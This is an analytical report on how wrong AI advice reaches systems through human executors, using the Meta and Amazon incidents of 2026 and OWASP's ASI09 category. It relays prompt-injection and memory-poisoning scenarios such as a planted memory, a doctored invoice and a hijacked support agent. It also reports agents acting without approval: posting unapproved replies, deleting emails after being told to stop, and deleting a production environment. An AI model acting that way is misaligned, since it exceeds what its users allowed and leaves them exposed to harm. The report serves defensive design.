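# Checking AI-generated instructions before people carry them out

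## How a wrong AI instruction reaches a system through a person

Companies keep their computer systems running through many small changes, such as giving a new team access to a folder, editing a firewall rule, restarting a database, or following a written procedure to replace a failed server. An employee who doesn't know how to make such a change can now ask an AI system, usually a large language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write plausible answers). The model writes a command or a list of steps, and the employee carries it out. The answer is sometimes wrong, and if the employee doesn't notice, the change still goes through because the employee is authorized to make it.

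Much of the recent work on AI security concerns AI systems that make changes themselves instead of instructing a person to make them. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an autonomous agent as one that works through several steps on its own, using the model to plan, a local memory, and tools. An agent control is a safeguard that acts on what an agent does, such as a limit on its permissions, a prompt that asks a person to approve an action, an isolated environment, or a log of actions.

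A wrong instruction is one or more steps from an AI system that would not do what the reader wants, or would do it but also cause harm, whether or not anyone intended that result. The executor is the person who carries out the instruction with their own permissions.

### One request, two paths

Suppose a team of twelve analysts cannot read a folder of sales data in their company's cloud storage, and an administrator asks the company's AI assistant for a fix. The right fix is to add the analysts to the small group that already has access. The assistant instead proposes giving read access to "all-staff", a group of 4,000 people that includes outside contractors. This would also let the whole group read a spreadsheet of individual commission payments in the same folder. The analysts would get their data, so anyone who tested the fix by asking them would hear that it worked.

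If the assistant is an agent with the right tools, it looks up the folder's access list and then issues a tool call, a structured request that contains the folder, the group and the level of access. The agent controls can act in the software between the agent and the storage service, before the service receives the request.

If the assistant has no tool for changing access, or can only read, it replies that the analysts lack access and gives the administrator a command that grants it to all-staff. She copies the command into her own terminal and runs it. The storage service checks that she is allowed to change access to this folder and makes the change, so 4,000 people can now open the spreadsheet. The assistant would have made the same change itself if it could, but it only looked up an access list and wrote a reply, both of which it had permission to do.

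Published designs for agent controls depend heavily on the tool call. In *Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks and How to Fix Them*, a guide from the login software company Auth0, the agent starts with no permissions. For each task, the application creates a short-lived identifier with the right to call particular tools, and deletes that right when the task ends. The user receives a specific approval question on their phone ("Do you want to buy 3 headphones"), and the agent gets no access token until the user agrees. The cloud provider AWS describes a layer that scores every tool call on six signals before execution and can block the call. The signals include known phrases for hijacking an agent, credentials in the call and destructive operations. *Zero-Trust for Agents* (Bouzoukas, 2025), a single-author preprint, similarly combines short-lived permissions, runtime checks that halt actions,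 and logs that nobody can rewrite.

| Agent control | What it inspects | The agent makes the change | A person makes the change on the agent's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limit | Whether the agent may call this tool on this folder | Reacts: refuses the call if the agent may not change access | No reaction. The storage service checks the administrator's rights, which suffice |
| Approval prompt | A tool call that awaits execution | Reacts: holds the call until someone approves it | No reaction, as there is no call to hold |
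| Isolated environment | Which systems the agent's actions can reach | Reacts: the change fails, or affects only a copy | No reaction. The administrator works outside the environment |
| Action log | The calls the agent makes | Records the grant of access | Records at most the look-up of the access list |

Approval prompts protect less than the table suggests. An administrator reading the prompt has the same knowledge and sees the same confident explanation as she would in a chat reply, so she may well approve the grant for the same reasons she would have typed it. The prompt does at least show her the exact change, which she could miss in a chat reply if it were the fourth step of six.

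### Why the log contains only the person's name

A storage service logs what it can verify, which is the account that sent the request, the time, and the change. When an administrator carries out an AI assistant's instruction, that account is the administrator's. The conversation with the assistant is in another product's records, if anyone kept it, and usually nothing links the two. A pasted command doesn't show where it came from. An investigator who starts from the storage log finds an authorised administrator making an authorised change, and naturally concludes that the cause was "human error". PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, a security vendor's summary of the problem, describes the agent's role as "invisible to forensics". A company that counts its AI incidents from system logs will probably undercount them.

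Keeping the conversation helps establish later what an AI assistant told a user. *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents* describes a health-data assistant that Velida built as a side project. It stores every message with its author, a timestamp and the names of the tools called for this purpose. Velida concedes that an administrator could alter these records. A company would still have to connect the stored advice to the change the user made in the other system, for instance by requiring a ticket number on both.

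An agent that acts directly can leave the same gap. Auth0 warns against giving an agent the user's access token. With that token, the agent can appear in the other service's log as the user, so the action log in the table reliably identifies the agent only when the agent has its own account.

### OWASP's category ASI09

The closest thing to a standard description of the problem is Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09), the ninth entry in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025). OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, released the list on 9 December 2025 after work with more than 100 contributors. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project, says attackers use deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations to exploit people's excessive trust in an agent's output and obtain unsafe or fraudulent approvals. Microsoft, restating the category, adds authority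 bias, the habit of deferring to whoever seems to be the expert. Auth0 reports that OWASP describes the agent as an untraceable "bad influence" that gets a human to perform "the final, audited action".

In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker plants false text in an office assistant's stored memory, and the text influences how the assistant verifies a supplier payment. The assistant tells a finance employee that it has verified the policy requirements and that the payment is safe, and the employee approves the fraudulent payment. Auth0 relays three more scenarios from the OWASP document. A doctored invoice leads a finance assistant to recommend an urgent payment to the attacker's bank account. A hijacked IT support agent cites real ticket numbers to a new employee and collects the employee's login details. A compromised coding assistant suggests a clean one-line fix, and when the developer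 pastes it in, it runs a script that sends the company's code to an outsider. This last scenario is the closest to the folder request because the developer personally carries out the harmful step.

These are scenarios, and there was little evidence behind ASI09 when the list came out. The launch post for *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives a real incident or demonstrated exploit for six of the ten categories, but not for ASI09. PointGuard AI describes invoice fraud and similar cases "in production" but gives no company or date. Better evidence now comes from incidents such as the advice that exposed data at Meta in March 2026, and from experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking.

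OWASP recommends nine mitigations, which Velida quotes and tries against his own assistant. Three concern the agent's own actions. They are multi-step approval before risky actions, a preview that shows the expected side effects without changing anything, and software that compares the agent's sequence of actions with an approved baseline. As written, the first two don't help an administrator typing into her own terminal, but the baseline comparison can help indirectly. Velida points out that an answer full of specific health figures, given without a single tool call, is almost certainly invented. By the same reasoning, an assistant that recommends all-staff without having looked up who belongs to it should trigger an alert.

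Other measures produce records and reports, including tamper-proof logs of queries and agent actions, and monitoring over time for exposed sensitive data and risky actions. Users can also flag suspicious behaviour, which can trigger a review or a temporary lockdown, but only if they suspect something is wrong. These measures are useful to an investigator and perhaps to the next user.

The remaining three can reach the executor before she acts. OWASP asks for cues such as "low certainty" or "unverified source" beside the advice, with closer human oversight where the stakes are higher. It also asks for source identifiers, timestamps and integrity hashes (short codes that reveal later tampering) on all recommendations, and for red borders, banners or confirmation prompts on high-risk advice, along with staff training. People may not reliably heed such cues. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a user study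 of deception through agents, found that awareness of a risk often did not lead people to protect themselves, and that effective warnings should interrupt the work and be easy to verify. Source labels are also limited, because a valid hash on an outdated page proves only that nobody has altered the page.

### Error and disinformation

Disinformation is false information that someone spreads on purpose, so the term "internal disinformation" fits only some of these cases. It fits the doctored invoice but not the all-staff advice, which was a bad answer from the model that nobody wanted.

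OWASP's material covers both kinds. The overview in Sotiropoulos's slides starts with attackers, while his slide on ASI09 starts more broadly, with users who place too much trust in an agent's recommendations or explanations. The 2025 edition of OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models had an entry called Misinformation for false but credible outputs that mislead users, a definition that does not require an attacker. OWASP (2026) has since announced a new edition of that list. Cardiff University's *The Dark Side of Digital Influence* (2024) makes the general point that technical systems can have a harmful influence without anyone having bad intentions.

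Velida considers unintentional over-trust the bigger risk for an assistant like his, because language models present retrieved facts and made-up claims in the same even tone. This is one developer's judgement about a side project and isn't based on counted incidents. It very likely holds for ordinary office use, though, because mistakes can happen without anyone having the motive and access to plant a falsehood.

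Whether a wrong instruction comes from a model's mistake or an attacker, the executor has the same confident paragraph and the same permissions, and she can't tell from the text which it was. A check on whether the change is right can therefore stop both. The check's designer does need to account for the difference, because a model's mistakes don't adapt to the check, but an attacker can study it and write the false instruction to pass, or corrupt the document that a reviewer would consult.

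### Where a check can sit

Between the material behind the assistant's answer and the changed system there are five places for a check:

1. The source. A source check finds out which document or data the instruction rests on, and whether it is current and authoritative. In the folder case, someone asks where the assistant got the idea that analysts should read sales data through all-staff.
2. The text of the instruction. A person or a program reads the command itself and looks for known trouble, such as a grant of access to any company-wide group.
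3. The predicted effect. An effect check works out what a change would do, by analysis, simulation or trial run, before anyone makes it. Here it would list who could open the folder afterwards, and 4,000 names in place of a few dozen would be hard to miss.
4. A second approval. Another person, or another model, has to agree. The approval is worth more as an independent check, in which the reviewer works out an answer without first seeing the one to be checked.
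5. Limits at execution, with rollback. The storage service can refuse very large grants whoever asks for them, or let them expire after a day. For other kinds of change there is the staged rollout, which applies the change to a small part of the system first and widens it only if measurements stay normal. Rollback returns the system to its state before the change.

In the folder case, rollback takes away the access but doesn't retrieve the copies people made in the meantime.

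### A simple product for expected harm

A rough formula helps in comparing these places:

expected harm = chance the instruction is wrong × chance the executor follows it if wrong × chance it then passes the remaining checks × damage

Suppose employees ask an AI for 1,000 instructions a month and 2% of them are wrong. People follow half of the wrong ones, existing checks miss 40% of those, and each resulting change does $10,000 of damage on average. The expected harm is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $10,000 = $40 per instruction, or $40,000 a month from four harmful changes. An effect check that catches three of the four would reduce the expected harm to $10,000 a month.

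Checks at different points lower different terms in the product. A source check can stop a wrong instruction before it reaches the executor, or give her a reason not to follow it. Text checks, effect checks and second approvals mostly lower the chance that a wrong instruction passes. Limits at execution also reduce the damage, as does rollback when the damage is reversible. The four agent controls in the table lower none of the four terms on the advice path.

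The product leaves out what checks cost. If the effect check wrongly flags 5% of correct instructions (its false alarm rate), and employees go ahead with all 980 correct instructions, it raises 49 false alarms a month alongside its three real ones. At half an hour each, the false alarms take about 25 hours of work, which costs little compared with the 30,000 dollars of harm avoided. If the average damage were 100 dollars, the same check would save 300 dollars and hardly be worth running. People who see 49 false alarms for every three real ones may also start to click through them all, which would raise the chance that a wrong instruction passes.

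The terms also depend on one another, so it is risky to multiply rates measured in different settings. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of wrong instructions. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of wrong instructions get past both. If the second reviewer has read the assistant's explanation and finds it as persuasive as the first did, that share could be close to 20%, and the second review would add little protection.

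## The advice that exposed data at Meta in March 2026

An incident similar to the all-staff example happened in March 2026 at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. An AI agent posted wrong technical advice on a forum but took no other action. An engineer followed the advice, and for almost two hours other employees could open company and user data they had no permission to see.

### What happened, and where each detail comes from

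An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer had an in-house AI agent analyse the question, and the agent posted its answer in the thread without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and when an employee acted on it, engineers gained access to data they shouldn't have seen. The access lasted almost two hours, and Meta rated the incident SEV1 on its internal severity scale.

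The Information broke the story. Its reporter, Jyoti Mann, had seen internal Meta communications and an incident report, and the details about the forum question, the colleague's use of the agent and the missing approval come from those documents. Two retellings of her article, Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* and Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), say the person who acted on the advice had also asked the question. Engadget adds that, according to Meta's internal report, unspecified additional issues led to the breach. Privacy Guides reports that an employee said other security issues had made the incident more severe. The bad advice probably wasn't the only cause.

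Meta's account consists mostly of statements its spokesperson Tracy Clayton gave The Verge for *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Clayton compared the agent to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can take actions for its user, and said it ran within a secure development environment. Clayton also said that the agent took no technical action beyond posting the inaccurate advice, and that "no user data was mishandled". That last claim concerns what people did with the data, so it could be true even if unauthorised employees were able to read it. Engadget cites a source who saw no evidence that anyone took advantage of the access, and suggests this may have been luck.

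Neither Clayton's statements nor the retellings of The Information's article specify which setting or command was involved. The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026) refers to "misconfigured access" and says Meta revoked unintended permissions and reviewed how it deploys agents. It names no source for these details, so they may be a journalist's inference from the outcome.

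Some details changed as the story spread. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, calls SEV1 Meta's highest rating, but The Verge and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, which relays The Information, call it the second-highest. Second-highest is very likely right, since The Information had seen the incident report. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says the exposure lasted over two hours, while most accounts say almost two. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* dates the event to 18 March, but the only report it lists, The Verge's article, says it happened "last week".

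More seriously, some versions change who did what. In ACS's version, the agent "inadvertently provided access" to the data. The machine-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) says the agent gave inaccurate advice and "acted without approval", and the accompanying explanation refers to "the AI's autonomous harmful actions". A reader could easily conclude that the agent had changed the permissions. A security team that believed this would tighten the agent's permissions, which would not stop an engineer from using their own permissions to follow bad advice.

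### The unapproved post and the wrong advice

The agent at Meta posted a reply that nobody had approved, and the reply contained bad advice. According to The Verge, only the engineer who had started the agent was supposed to see the reply. An agent control could have prevented the post, because posting to a forum is an action. Meta could have denied the agent permission to post, or held each reply until that engineer approved it.

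It isn't public whether Meta had such an approval step and it failed, or whether the agent only had an instruction to wait. An instruction is much weaker because the agent can ignore it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of safety and alignment, asked OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and told it to confirm before acting. Privacy Guides recounts that it began deleting them anyway and carried on after she told it to stop. An approval step is dependable only if the software between the agent and the forum blocks posts that haven't been approved. The secure development environment that Clayton mentioned evidently didn't keep the agent off the forum.

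No agent control could have determined whether the advice was right. Suppose the approval step had worked, but the colleague had clicked "approve" without reading the reply. The same text would have appeared in the thread, and the employee who asked the question would have had the same reasons to follow it. The only difference is that the agent would have had a person's recorded permission to post, and the data would still have been open to the wrong people for two hours.

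It is fairly realistic to assume that some people will approve carelessly. ACS cites a study by the AI company Anthropic in which about 20% of new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act with full automatic approval, and the share rose above 40% as users gained experience. Those users were approving steps in their own coding work, and people may take more care over a post that colleagues will read. But even a careful reader needs to know the subject. The colleague at Meta had asked an agent to analyse the question, which suggests but doesn't prove that they didn't have the answer ready.

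In the earlier example of 1,000 AI instructions a month, four harmful changes got through and cost $40,000. If a colleague had to approve every instruction but read only one in five and caught half of the errors in those, approval would stop 10% of the wrong instructions. The company would expect 3.6 harmful changes a month instead of 4 and save $4,000.

Approval would be a better check if the colleague had to state, for example, whether anyone had tried the advice and on what system, rather than only whether to post the reply. People can answer falsely, but an honest "no" beside the reply would have given the employee at Meta a specific reason to test the advice.

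### The notice that the reply came from a bot

The agent's reply had a footer identifying it as automated. Clayton told The Verge that "the employee interacting with the system" was fully aware that it was automated, citing the footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. This employee could be the colleague who started the agent, but the mention of a reply in the thread better fits the employee who received the advice.

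On that reading, the employee knew the advice came from a bot and followed it anyway. One incident can't show how often such notices work, because cases where an engineer sees the footer and runs a test first don't make the news. Experiments are more informative, and the most relevant one is about quarrels between people.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no notice. A second saw a permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's banner added that this has been shown to harm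 relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how right they had been in the conflict, and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

The plain notice had no detectable effect on any measure. People who saw it rated the chatbot within 0.08 standard deviations of those who saw no notice on trust, perceived objectivity and the other ratings. The stronger warnings lowered trust and perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but didn't reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The stronger warnings could still have a small benefit, because the margins of error on how right people felt include reductions of about 0.2 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about.

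The study looked at advice about quarrels, not servers, and flattery may influence people in ways that a wrong command doesn't. It also measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised. Still, like Meta's footer, the plain notice told people little that was new, because they probably already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Clayton says the same of the employee at Meta.

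Tests of warnings about mistakes have had similar results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments relevant to AI systems that give information on an organisation's behalf, including employers' internal knowledge tools. General warnings were among the easiest measures for an organisation to introduce but had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far they took its advice. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, measures that drew attention to the source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false claims from an AI influenced them as much as before.

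Blanchard and colleagues help explain this by distinguishing between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it. A notice mainly makes people more sceptical. An engineer can agree that bots make mistakes but still use an answer because the work has to get done and there is no quick way to check it. Few of the reviewed experiments measured scepticism or checking directly, so they don't show at which step the warnings fail.

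*The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests two further reasons. People who see the same disclaimer on every answer stop noticing it, and some may take an admission of possible error as a sign of honesty, which would raise their trust. The first reason is plausible in Meta's case if the footer is the same on right and wrong replies. If 2% of an agent's replies are wrong, an employee who reads fifty of them sees the footer on about 49 right replies and one wrong one.

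Labels have some effect on how people judge a text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found the effect in its title, but the wider effects were limited. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that people could tell the styles of advice apart without any label, so disclosure wasn't the main influence on their judgement. But when the label said "expert", the style made less difference to how people rated the advice's quality, trusted it and would rely on it. If a colleague copied an agent's answer into a forum under their own name, readers would credit it to a knowledgeable engineer and might examine it less closely than they would a bot's. So Meta has a good reason to keep the footer, even if it can't rely on it to prevent harm.

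More specific information seems to work better than a general disclaimer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared answers from a fictional model. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers, while explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues think sources help because they make checking easier, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. They also cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which people caught more errors after reading a description of where the AI system tended to fail. For a forum agent, a specific footer might read "The agent has not tested this command or checked who would gain access." Unlike a general disclaimer, it would show the engineer what to check next.

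### "A human could have given the same advice"

Clayton defended the agent by saying it had only posted inaccurate advice, which a human could also have done. The Verge replied that a human might have tested further and made a fuller judgement before sharing the answer.

Clayton's point is correct, since people have always posted wrong answers on company forums, and an engineer who follows one causes the same damage whoever wrote it. But that doesn't make the incident less worrying. If one employee acting in good faith on a forum answer could open sensitive data to unauthorised colleagues, Meta was already exposed to the same accident from a human answer. The additional issues in its internal report are consistent with this. The natural place for a check is therefore the change itself, either with an effect check before the engineer makes it or with a limit in the system that receives it.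 Either would work equally well whether the advice came from a colleague or an agent.

The Verge's argument implies an earlier check, before anyone posts the answer. A colleague who isn't sure can try the command on a test system, say that they are guessing, or not reply. Forum readers therefore assume, without thinking about it, that somebody has probably tried a confident answer. That assumption is unsafe when an agent answers every question it receives in the same confident tone. Meta could require someone to test an agent's advice before it is posted, or require the post to say that nobody has tested it.

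How much this would help depends on how careful the humans were. The Verge only says "might", and plenty of people post untested guesses. Clayton didn't compare the error rate of the agent's answers with that of employees' answers, so it's hard to say how much testing Meta lost when the agent answered instead of a person.

Comparing the agent's error with a single human mistake also ignores the number of answers. If employees answer 100 questions a month and 2% of the answers are wrong, the forum gets two wrong answers. An agent with the same error rate that answers 1,000 questions adds twenty. Meta's experience with AI-generated code gives some reason to worry about this. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* cites Reuters findings that code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features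 rose 36%. TechSpot, covering the same findings, quotes an internal post from April 2026 saying that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Other internal posts reported a 40% rise in major technical and security incidents. The April post concerns what agents did themselves, and the 40% isn't broken down by cause, so neither is much evidence about bad advice. They do make it risky to extend Clayton's point from one forum reply to Meta's agents in general.

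Clayton also blamed the lack of checking, saying Meta would have avoided the incident had "the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks". Frank Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, reads this as shifting the blame to human error. "Known better" is a weak defence if the engineer was the person who had asked the question, since people ask because they don't know. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, gave ITPro a more useful account of the problem, saying that the agent could cause a breach without privileged access if a human trusted its output.

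The stronger half of Clayton's sentence is the part about "other checks". The engineer could perhaps have tried the change on a copy, asked the team responsible for the data, or compared who had access before and after. Whether any of these was practical depends on the setting involved and on Meta's tools. Leaving such checks to individual engineers also takes a lot of their time. Checking 1,000 instructions a month by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 167 hours, compared with 25 hours to handle the false alarms from the automatic effect check in the earlier example. People under time pressure will skip much of that work, especially when most of the answers they check turn out to be fine.

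A source check is harder to assess, because Clayton didn't say what the agent based its advice on. The agent may have drawn on a bad document or made up the answer. In the Amazon incident of the same month, the advice came from an outdated wiki.

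## The advice from an outdated wiki at Amazon in March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website and app had several outages within a week. In one of them, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated page on Amazon's internal wiki. Because the origin of the advice is roughly known, unlike at Meta, the incident gives some idea of what a source check could have done.

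### Amazon's account and the internal documents

Most of what is public about the incident comes from an Amazon post disputing a Financial Times story. Amazon says the engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki", and that none of the week's outages involved AI-written code. It calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems let a user error spread further than they should have. Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance, which could mean a corrected wiki page, new rules for using AI tools, or both.

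Amazon's claim that the incident was "unrelated to AI" is hard to accept. The incident required both wrong advice and a system in which one engineer's mistake could do wide damage, but Amazon counts only the system as the cause. Fixing the system first is sensible, but the engineer presumably wouldn't have made this mistake without the advice. Quinn (2026), a cloud-cost consultant, describes the same chain of events in a scathing column, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, and calls it "not the defense Amazon thinks it is".

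Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays reporting by the Financial Times and CNBC, which both saw internal documents that suggest a wider problem. A document for a 10 March meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shop's infrastructure, wrote that safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established yet. He announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

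The two accounts conflict less than the coverage suggests. Amazon's claim that only one incident involved AI tools covers a single week, while the deleted reference covered several months. An "AI-assisted change" can also be one that an engineer writes by hand after asking a chatbot, which wouldn't count as AI-written code. It isn't known whether the reference was deleted because it was wrong or embarrassing.

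Sources disagree about what Amazon did next. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts the Financial Times's report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies adding any approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, but Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the extra reviews as fact. Treadwell's phrase "controlled friction" doesn't settle the matter, because it could also mean automatic tests or slower rollouts.

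The worst outage that week lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. Roytburg's headline attributes the website's crash to the wiki advice, but Amazon hasn't connected the two. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon blamed the six-hour outage on an erroneous code deployment. An engineer could have written that code by hand on the AI tool's advice, so the outage and the wiki incident may still be the same event, but there is no good evidence that they are. The length and cost of the wiki incident are therefore unknown.

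### The Kiro outage, where the agent made the change

In December 2025 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an outage in which an AI agent made the harmful change itself. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the Financial Times's account, which is based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, AWS's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild a whole environment. This interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, and nobody else had to approve the change, although AWS normally requires such approval.

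Amazon disputes both the scale and the cause. It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It blames misconfigured access controls, a mistake it says could occur "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". According to The Decoder, Amazon also said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. AWS then introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to the live systems that customers use.

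A permission limit, an isolated environment or an approval prompt could have stopped Kiro. Amazon says Kiro requests authorisation by default but lets users configure which actions it can take, so the engineers may have switched the prompt off or approved the deletion. None of these controls would have helped on the retail site because, according to Amazon, the AI tool there only gave advice.

Peer review could apply to changes proposed by either an agent or an engineer, though the reviewer may be wrong too. Amazon announced the new review only for AWS, although the retail site arguably needed it more.

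### How an old page becomes a confident answer

Amazon hasn't explained how its tool used the wiki, but the description fits a common method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents and passes them to the model along with the question. It typically works like this:

1. In advance, the software cuts every page into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. For each passage it computes a list of numbers that represents the meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
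2. When an employee asks a question, the software computes numbers for the question in the same way and picks the few passages that match best.
3. It pastes those passages into the prompt beside the question, often with an instruction to base the answer on them.
4. The model writes one answer in its own words.

Each step can hide the page's age from the reader. An out-of-date notice at the top of the wiki page ends up in the first passage, while the command the engineer needs may be in the fourth. The matching favors similarity of subject, so an old page that uses the engineer's wording can rank above a newer page that uses different terms. Wikis usually store the date of the last edit separately from the text, and the model receives it only if a developer has arranged for that. The model can also combine a step from a 2022 page with a step from a 2025 page in one smooth paragraph.

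An engineer who had searched the wiki herself could have noticed the date, the warning at the top, or a colleague's comment that the steps no longer worked. A chat reply gives her only the instructions, so they look current.

### How often outdated documents mislead models

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often a single outdated document turns a model's right answer into a wrong one. They collected 317 questions whose correct answer had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 about software and 70 about the policies of online platforms. For each question they prepared two documents in the same format, one supporting the old answer and one supporting the new. They counted an answer as overturned only if the model had got the question right without any document.

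An outdated document overturned 30% of correct answers from Llama and 37% from Qwen, two families of freely downloadable models, even when the prompt didn't tell the model to trust the document. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Developers of company assistants often include such an instruction to keep the model from making things up. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials, so they could use documents well but were bad at telling which ones still applied.

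Software questions had the lowest rates, between 17% and 35% for the four open models that the researchers tested with the instruction. The rate reached 91% in medicine. The software figures probably understate the risk for an internal wiki. A model can draw on its training for public software, but that training usually doesn't cover how one company has arranged its servers. If the only page about those servers is out of date, the model has no correct information to check it against. The experiment excludes such cases because it counts only questions that the model could already answer.

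Outdated documents also caused errors in a more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It answered between 92% and 100% of the questions correctly without documents, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Turning retrieval off isn't a good alternative, since what a model learns in training also goes out of date. All twelve models in the medical test did almost perfectly on changes that were years old, but on recent changes GPT-4o got 76% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 87%.

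For each of 50 questions, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, changing only the stated date of the question. The document still applied on the first date but not on the second, yet the models' answers changed only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the document had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched in 47 when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less. Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking documents partly by how recent they were and whether something had replaced them. With reliable dates, this lowered the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, which helped but left most of the problem unsolved.

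In those tests the model received one document at a time, but a search of a real wiki often returns old and new pages together. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for outdated information in retrieval, included that situation in its tests of three models. The models did fairly well when the search returned only relevant passages, but adding outdated ones substantially lowered their accuracy and increased harmful answers. The best model scored only 51.7% overall. The models did worse with only outdated passages than with no relevant passages, which is a fairly strong reason for an assistant to give no instructions when the only page it can find has expired.

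### What a source check includes

Wharton's advice after the Amazon outages includes making agents cite up-to-date sources. A useful source check needs more than a citation, because a reader can't tell from a page title whether the page is still right. It would have five parts:

- a link to the exact passage behind each step, so that the reader doesn't have to search a long page;
- the date on which someone last reviewed the page, which is more informative than the last edit, since an edit may only have fixed a typo;
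- the name of the person or team responsible for the page;
- a comparison of the page with the live system, for facts that software can look up, such as server names and version numbers;
- an expiry date, after which the assistant withholds the steps and refers the reader to the owner.

Suppose a hotel-booking site is showing yesterday's prices. An engineer asks the company's assistant how to clear the price cache, which stores results so that the database doesn't have to look them up for every visitor. The assistant gives her a command that clears everything in the cache. It comes from a wiki page last reviewed in March 2023, when each of the company's six regions had its own cache and the command cleared only one of them. The six regions now share a single cache, so running the command would empty it for all of them and send the database more requests than it can handle.

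The middle column of the table shows what a source check finds. In the right-hand column, the assistant misreads a current page. The page lists a command for clearing one region's prices and a "clear everything" command for use only when the site is offline. The assistant overlooks that condition and recommends clearing everything.

| Part of the source check | Outdated page | Current page, misread |
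|---|---|---|
| Link to the passage | Opens the 2023 instructions | Opens the current instructions |
| Last review | March 2023 | Last month |
| Owner | A team that no longer exists | The team that runs the cache |
| Comparison with the live system | Six caches on the page, one in the system | One cache in both |
| Expiry | Expired in March 2024, so the assistant withholds the steps | Still valid, so the engineer gets the command |

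The source check catches the outdated page in several ways but passes the page that the AI misread, and the command would do the same damage in either case. The engineer could find the mistake by opening the link and comparing the passage with the command, which might take a minute. Some engineers will do that, and in the earlier experiment with 308 people, sources made people rely less on wrong answers. But a busy engineer who sees a row of reassuring labels could decide there is no need to look.

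The comparison with the live system is the hardest part to build, and probably the most valuable. A review date can mislead, because many old pages are still right and a page from last month can be wrong after yesterday's change. Reviewers can also easily click "still valid" without reading the page. The comparison doesn't depend on reviewers reading carefully, but it covers only facts that someone has put into a form software can check. It is easy to do this for the number of processors in a server, but hard for a claim like "the database can cope with an empty cache".

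Ahmed and colleagues' results also suggest how to write the expiry information. "Last reviewed in March 2023" gives the model only a date, and dates alone had little effect on its answers. "These steps stopped applying when we merged the caches in June 2025" is much more likely to change the answer. The best time to write that sentence is when the team makes the change that outdates the page. The company could treat a change to a live system as unfinished until the team has marked the affected wiki pages.

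### What the source check costs

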